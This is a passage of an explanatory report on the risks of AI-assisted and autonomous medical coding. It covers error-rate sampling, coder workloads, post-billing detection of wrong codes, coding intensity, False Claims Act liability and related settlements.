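KLAS describes 95% accuracy as the standard that people expect of human coders, but whether that rate justifies skipping review depends on what it measures. If it means that 95% of cases are fully right, then at the costs in the example above, review would save $20 per case and cost $10. The rate is also an average, and coding is presumably less accurate for cases just above the threshold than for the rest. IKS Health's *Why autonomous coding without oversight creates financial risk* describes a system that sends charts with confidence below 90% to a coder. That cutoff could be reasonable for outpatient visits where an error costs $100, but it would be too low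 for an inpatient stay where an error costs thousands.

Vendors are now moving into inpatient coding as well. In April 2026, another KLAS report, *AKASA Mid-Cycle Optimization Suite 2026* (Northrup and Partridge, 2026), described AKASA's inpatient software as keeping a person in the loop. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that by October the company was selling a version that codes inpatient stays with no human involvement, in under 90 seconds each. AKASA says that outside reviewers, who did not know whether codes came from the software or from expert coders, found that the software did at least as well on payment groups and principal diagnoses. The tests covered types of stay that make up 65% to 85% of a hospital's inpatient volume.

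Blinded comparison is the right kind of test, but the launch report gives no error rates. Matching the payment group is also easier than getting every code right. There seems to be no independent audit of the inpatient or outpatient bills that hospitals sent without review. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' own trade body, states in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) that "human validation remains essential".

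### Checking a sample

A hospital that bills automatically can still measure its error rate by having coders check a random sample. 3M's *What is autonomous coding* recommends that administrators be able to choose what percentage of qualifying visits the system holds back for these checks.

Suppose coders check 300 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

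(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.0%

When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. 119 clean cases would be enough to show that the error rate is below the 2.5% in the cost example. A single error among 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation depends on three conditions that are easy to break:

- The sample has to be random. If coders check only the cases that look odd, the result says nothing definite about the others.
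- The limit applies to the whole group of cases, not to each part of it. If the 300 cases came equally from ten specialties, each would have 30, and 30 clean cases only show that errors are below about 9.5%.
- The checkers have to find the errors. If they catch 80%, the limit rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

Checkers who see the software's codes first may follow them, so it would be safer for them to code the sample from scratch. For 300 cases, this would take 150 to 300 hours at the 30 to 60 minutes per inpatient chart that Pennic gives for human coders. Sampling also leaves errors in the unchecked cases uncorrected. At an error rate of 1%, 20,000 automatic bills would include 200 wrong ones.

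### Targets, planted errors and the coder's new job

When software bills the easy cases automatically, the cases left for human coders take longer on average. Suppose half of a hospital's cases take 10 minutes to code and half take 50, for an average of 30. If software takes over the easy half, it removes 50% of the cases but only 17% of the work, and the coders' average rises to 50 minutes. A manager who kept the old target of two cases an hour would give coders 30 minutes for cases that need 50.

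Assisted coding creates a similar risk. Nair cites productivity gains of 25% to 45% from coding automation. If a hospital raises targets to use up all the saved time, coders have no time left to search for missing codes. The hospital could instead reserve some of that time for searching, and judge coders partly on how many errors later checks find. No trial appears to have compared different targets for coders who use suggestions.

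A hospital could measure c directly by planting errors in the software's suggestions and counting how many its coders correct. Someone would have to fix any planted errors the coders missed before the bill goes out. If coders caught 40 of 50 planted wrong codes, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough for the cost example, because the required q would lie between 97.0% and 97.8%.

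Coders who know about planted errors might look harder than usual, so the test could overstate how many errors they normally catch, although the extra attention would be useful. Nobody seems to have published such a test with professional coders.

Nair expects coders to spend more of their time on auditing and complex cases. In the Korean hospital, the same five people already do both coding and quality control. But an auditor has to be able to build a list of diagnosis codes from the record, and beginners usually learn on the simple cases that software takes over. Coding the audit sample by hand would give them back some of that practice.

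## How wrong codes are found after billing, and who answers for them

Suppose the woman with pneumonia had her heart attack seven weeks before admission, the software proposed I21.4 (a recent heart attack) anyway, and the coder accepted it. The hospital bills Medicare $8,876 for a stay when it should have billed $4,244. The error will probably be found only if someone has a reason to compare the bill with the record.

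### From the claim to repayment

The payer's software checks the claim first. It can reject a code that does not exist or one that is not allowed to be listed first, but it has no access to the patient's notes. Pneumonia with a recent heart attack is a plausible combination, so this claim would probably pass. A payer could catch the error by comparing the claim with the patient's earlier ones. If Medicare also paid for the stay in which doctors treated the heart attack, its files would show that the heart attack happened more than 28 days earlier.

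A payer that doubts a claim can refuse it, ask for the medical record, or downcode it, which means paying at a lower level than the hospital billed. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, mentions insurers' automated claim audits and denials, and HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* reports that payers have started downcoding. Only a request for the record would settle this case. A reviewer who found the date of the heart attack would remove I21.4, and the hospital would owe Medicare $4,632.

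A hospital that discovers the error itself must report it and return the money, generally within 60 days of identifying the overpayment. *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (eCFR, 2026) covers overpayments that the hospital identifies within six years of receiving them. If the hospital is investigating in good faith whether other claims have the same problem, the deadline is suspended for up to 180 days after it identified the first overpayment. One wrong code can therefore oblige a hospital to look for many more. Medicare's example, reproduced by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), starts with a single claim whose code the doctor's documentation did not support.

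### Errors that nobody reports back

Who looks for an error depends largely on who loses money by it.

| Error on the woman's bill | Who loses | Who has a financial reason to look |
|---|---|---|
| I21.4 reported, heart attack seven weeks old | Medicare | Medicare |
| I21.4 left out, heart attack one week old | The hospital | The hospital |
| Wrong second MCC beside a correct I21.4 | Nobody | Nobody, though the code misleads researchers |

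The payer has little reason to point out a missing code that would raise the bill. Suppose the software wrongly adds an MCC, the costliest kind of secondary diagnosis, in 100 stays and misses a valid MCC in 100 others. The payer audits a fifth of all claims and reports every unsupported code it finds. The hospital then hears about roughly 20 cases of over-coding and none of under-coding. A manager who judged the software by the payer's denials would think it only over-codes, and might raise its threshold for adding a code, which would produce more missing codes.

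Hospitals can correct for this by checking their own bills for omissions, as the Korean screening program did for unusually costly stays. But a hospital that searches only for omissions that would raise its payment will miss errors that led to overpayment. Neither hospitals nor payers have much reason to look for missing codes that don't affect payment, such as those for the suicide attempts that Danish staff left uncoded.

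In Germany, statutory insurers send doubtful hospital bills to the Medizinischer Dienst, a medical review service. Under rules that took effect in 2022, in section 275c of the fifth book of the Social Code, an insurer may have 5%, 10% or 15% of a hospital's bills checked, depending on how many earlier bills passed review. If a review does not lower the bill, the insurer pays the hospital €300. This payment gives insurers a reason to choose bills carefully, but it does not address under-coding. The Hospital Financing Act generally bars a hospital from correcting a bill it has already sent, except to carry out a review finding or a court judgment. If a coder does not notice that the software failed to suggest a code, the hospital may therefore be unable to add it after billing.

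### When software repeats an error

Human coders make mistakes for many different reasons, but software that misreads "recent MI" may repeat the mistake in every record that contains the phrase. Suppose a hospital bills 20,000 stays a year and 200 of them each contain a $4,632 error. If the errors are independent, and each is as likely to lower the payment as to raise it, they would roughly cancel out, usually leaving a net effect within $131,000 of zero. The hospital would still have to return each overpayment it identified.

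If all 200 errors come from one fault that raises the payment, Medicare overpays by $926,400 a year. Over the six years the repayment rule covers, the total is about $5.6 million on 1,200 claims.

The repeated error is easier to find if someone samples the stays that carry the code. Suppose the hospital reports I21.4 as a secondary diagnosis in 500 stays a year, including the 200 wrong ones. A random sample of ten from those 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of the errors, compared with 10% for a sample of ten from all 20,000 stays. Once found, the fault can be stopped with one change to the software, whereas scattered errors need attention from every coder.

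Payers often look for over-coding by comparing hospitals and flagging the ones that use a code unusually often. This works when one hospital over-codes, but if most of the hospitals used the same software and it over-coded for all of them, none would stand out.

### Payment rules and coding intensity

*Coding intensity* is the number and severity of diagnoses that providers report for similar patients. Financial incentives affected it long before current AI tools existed. The best-known evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise have traditional Medicare. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member. This amount is higher for sicker members, as measured by a risk score based partly on their diagnoses.

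Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. If payment were proportional to the score, a plan that should get $1,000 a month for a member would get between $1,060 and $1,160. Coding was more intense where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, which makes sense because insurers need doctors to record the diagnoses.

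The finding predates today's AI tools and concerns payment rules, so it does not show what software does to coding. It also does not mean that 6% to 16% of the diagnoses were false, because some of the gap could be under-coding in traditional Medicare. Diagnoses there do not affect most payments to providers (hospital stays are an exception), so doctors have less reason to record every condition. According to UT Austin (2015), Geruso proposed giving less weight in the payment formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

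A private plan that pays the hospital by DRG saves money by removing an MCC from the bill, but the same condition may raise the plan's income when it reports its members' diagnoses to the government.

### Whether AI tools have raised costs

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US insurers, blames AI-assisted coding for part of the recent rise in hospital costs. HealthLeaders describes an analysis in which inpatient costs per member rose about 9% at some of the association's plans between 2023 and 2024. The association attributed about a fifth of that increase, just under two percentage points, to more intense coding without more care. According to HCC Buddy, the growth in complex cases was concentrated in 10% of hospitals.

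Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* that a second analysis put the added cost at $942 million through 2025. About 70% of that cost came from secondary diagnoses that moved a stay into a higher payment class, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). One example was anemia after major bowel surgery. Another, in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, was anemia from blood loss in maternity patients. The association notes that a single laboratory value can suggest such a diagnosis, which makes it easy for software to detect.

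The insurers' evidence that care did not change is a fair reason to question whether the payment is worth it, but it doesn't establish that the codes were wrong. For example, coders aren't allowed to infer anemia from a hemoglobin result, but software can prompt a doctor to document it, and the code may then be legitimate even if the patient's treatment stays the same. Monitoring alone can justify a secondary diagnosis, and the claim may show little of that monitoring.

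Claims also do not show whether software or a person first thought of a code. An increase during years when hospitals bought AI tools may come partly from the tools and partly from other efforts to improve documentation. The American Hospital Association calls the assertions that AI raises costs unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an aging population. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that billing companies blame the billing system itself. Both sides have money at stake, but GAO does not, and it considers the overall effect on spending uncertain.

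The evidence on AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, is somewhat better, but most of it concerns codes for how complex an outpatient visit was.

- Trilliant Health, an analytics company, studied six health systems that adopted scribes. HLTH (2026) reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The coding rules for these visits changed in 2021, in the middle of that period, so scribes can't take all the credit or blame. Trilliant's research chief told Healthcare Innovation that the increase may reflect more accurate documentation.
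- Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared 698 doctors who adopted scribes with 867 who did not. UCSF reports that adopters billed 5.8% more in relative value units, Medicare's measure of a doctor's work, with no rise in denials. TechTarget puts the gain at $3,044 a year per doctor and adds that adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week, so only part of it can come from coding.

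An October report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute attributes higher costs to AI scribes and billing tools. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all admit in private that scribes increase coding intensity. Her statement does not show how much of the increase comes from better records and how much from inflated ones.

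Scribes also introduce errors that a coder cannot easily catch. If a scribe writes a diagnosis that the doctor never made, and the doctor signs the note without noticing, the record supports a code for that diagnosis. A coder who reads every word of the note can still approve the false diagnosis, and an auditor probably would too. Only the doctor, a recording of the visit or a contradiction elsewhere in the record could reveal the error, and GAO notes that some scribes do not keep recordings.

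### What the law means by "knowingly"

In the US, an honest coding mistake normally leads to repayment. The False Claims Act, the main federal law against overbilling the government, applies to anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one. A software company could therefore be liable as well as a hospital.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2020), a person acts knowingly if they actually know that the information is false, or if they act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) that the test is what the defendant actually thought and believed. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a claim is false and intentionally avoiding finding out. Reckless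 disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submitting it anyway.

A coder who accepts I21.4 without suspecting an error meets none of these definitions. Automation bias might support the defense, since a person who trusts the software is not conscious of the risk. But if an internal sample shows that 40% of these codes are wrong and the hospital keeps billing them, the government has a strong argument for reckless disregard. If managers hear the coders' warnings and cancel the sample to avoid seeing the result, that looks like deliberate ignorance.

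For the 1,200 claims in the earlier example, simple repayment would be $5.6 million. Under the False Claims Act, the hospital would instead owe three times the government's loss, or $16.7 million, plus a penalty of at least $5,000 per claim before adjustment for inflation, which adds at least $6 million. A court can reduce the multiple from three to two if the hospital reports what it knows within 30 days, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any action has started and without knowing of an investigation.

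A hospital can also break the law by keeping an overpayment that began as an innocent mistake. After the repayment deadline, an overpayment that the hospital has identified counts as an obligation under the same act. A hospital that samples its software's bills, finds errors and does nothing is therefore in a worse legal position than before it checked. This might tempt some hospitals not to check, though the rule on deliberate ignorance limits how far they can safely avoid it.

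### Audits of private Medicare plans

For Medicare Advantage, the government checks diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV). Auditors sample a plan's members and check whether their patient records support the diagnoses (Analysis Group, 2026). This resembles a coder's own check, except that auditors start from codes the plan has already reported and look for missing evidence.

How much a plan has to repay depends on whether auditors extrapolate, which means applying the sample's error rate to all members. Suppose auditors check 200 members of a plan with 50,000 and find an average overpayment of $300. The plan would owe $60,000 for the sampled members alone, an amount unlikely to change how a large insurer codes. Extrapolation would raise the repayment to $15 million, ignoring any allowance for sampling error, and a sum that large is likely to change the insurer's coding.

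A 2023 rule allowed extrapolation, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on 25 September 2025 in a case brought by the insurer Humana (Mintz, *The RADV Odyssey*, 2025). Medicare has continued the audits anyway. A January 2026 memo confirmed plans to audit payment years 2020 to 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. As of March, Medicare had not decided whether to extrapolate for 2020, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

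On 16 November 2026, Medicare proposed further changes to these audits. It estimates that they could recover an average of about $9 billion per payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). Public comments are due by 19 January 2027. The same proposal would make it easier for Medicare to remove providers suspected of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026).

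The health department's inspector general audits plans separately. In September 2026 it reported almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to two plans, one run by Humana and one by UnitedHealthcare (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Errors in these audits can be years old by the time the plan hears of them, so a coder who accepted a wrong suggestion in 2020 is unlikely to learn much from a finding in 2026.

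### Settlements that involve software

The closest case to a software error is that of the hospital system University of Colorado Health (UCHealth), which settled in November 2024 and paid $23 million over emergency visits billed from November 2017 to March 2021. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, UCHealth automatically billed a visit at the highest of five levels if staff checked the patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient spent in the department. Stays under an hour were exempt. A three-hour visit with four checks would qualify, however minor the illness.

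The government alleged that UCHealth knew the rule was wrong. Its coders had complained repeatedly, patients had complained too, and Medicare's reports kept identifying UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for that code. UCHealth answered individual patients but did not change the rule. Half of the $23 million was restitution, and the whistleblower who brought the case received $3.91 million. UCHealth admitted no liability, and the Justice Department's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing* says the claims are only allegations.

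According to the government, people in this case caught the error, and the organization went on billing. The case involved visit codes and a fixed rule, so it is little evidence about diagnosis suggestions from a model, but it suggests what evidence would matter. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, warns that outlier data could help show that a hospital knew its codes were inflated, and advises providers to verify the logic of their coding software. Ruttinger (2025), in *Avoiding False Claims Act Landmines in AI-Assisted Coding and Medical Billing*, writes that when software applies one rule to thousands of visits, every resulting claim may be a violation.

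In another case, the government alleged that the software overbilled by design. Vohra Wound Physicians, which treats wounds in nursing homes, agreed in November 2025 to pay $45 million. The Justice Department (2025) alleged in its complaint that until April 2023 the company's record system gave doctors only one option for removing dead tissue, "debridement", and billed it as the most expensive kind, with no way for doctors to choose another. Under the settlement, an independent organization must review the company's claims and information systems (Justice Department, *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*). This case also ended without a finding of liability.

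The largest recent settlements over diagnosis codes concern Medicare Advantage:

- Affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a health system with its own insurance plans, agreed to pay $556 million in January 2026 over allegedly invalid codes (Claims Journal's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Paying $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2026)). The allegations focused on large-scale "mining" for diagnoses and on additions to patients' notes. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect the government to look harder at AI tools, which increasingly do such mining.
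- The Villages Health, a Florida medical group, agreed to pay $541.5 million in August 2026, according to Azim, Whitten and colleagues (2026), in *Health Headlines*. The case began when the group reported its own invalid codes in December 2024, as Fierce Healthcare's *The Villages Health reaches $541M False Claims Act settlement with DOJ* recounts.
- Aetna, an insurer, agreed to pay $117.7 million. The government alleged that it had failed to withdraw inaccurate codes (ICD10monitor's *DOJ Announces $117.7 Million Settlement to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*).
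- Complete Health, a Florida company, agreed to pay $14.1 million. It had allegedly given coders and doctors incorrect guidance and prompted doctors to add unsupported diagnoses, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage provider to pay $14.1M to settle false diagnosis code allegations*.

None of these cases is about a wrong AI suggestion that a coder failed to notice, and there appears to be no published US case that is. Such a case would be hard to bring under the False Claims Act because usually nobody would have known about the error. The government would need evidence that someone at the hospital or the vendor knew of the risk, such as test results, complaints from coders or repeated denials for the same code.

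### Whether coders have time to validate

Professional standards make the coder responsible for the final check. Under AHIMA's definition of computer-assisted coding, people review and validate the codes that software generates. The American Hospital Association also relies on this safeguard in its response to the insurers, pointing to hospitals' legal, ethical and contractual duties to code appropriately.

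A volume target can make that duty impossible to fulfill. Suppose a hospital buys software and cuts the time allowed for an inpatient case from 30 minutes to 20. A coder who spends one minute checking each of fourteen suggestions has six minutes left, about enough to read one typical discharge summary and nothing else.

The software's log may mark all fourteen codes as "accepted by coder" even if the coder read little of the patient's record. If the log also includes times, it could show that coders routinely approve whole lists in under a minute. That would make it harder for the hospital to argue that it relied on human validation in good faith, particularly if it had set the coders' hourly target itself. A coder in that position has some responsibility to speak up, but managers decide how many cases the coder must finish each hour.
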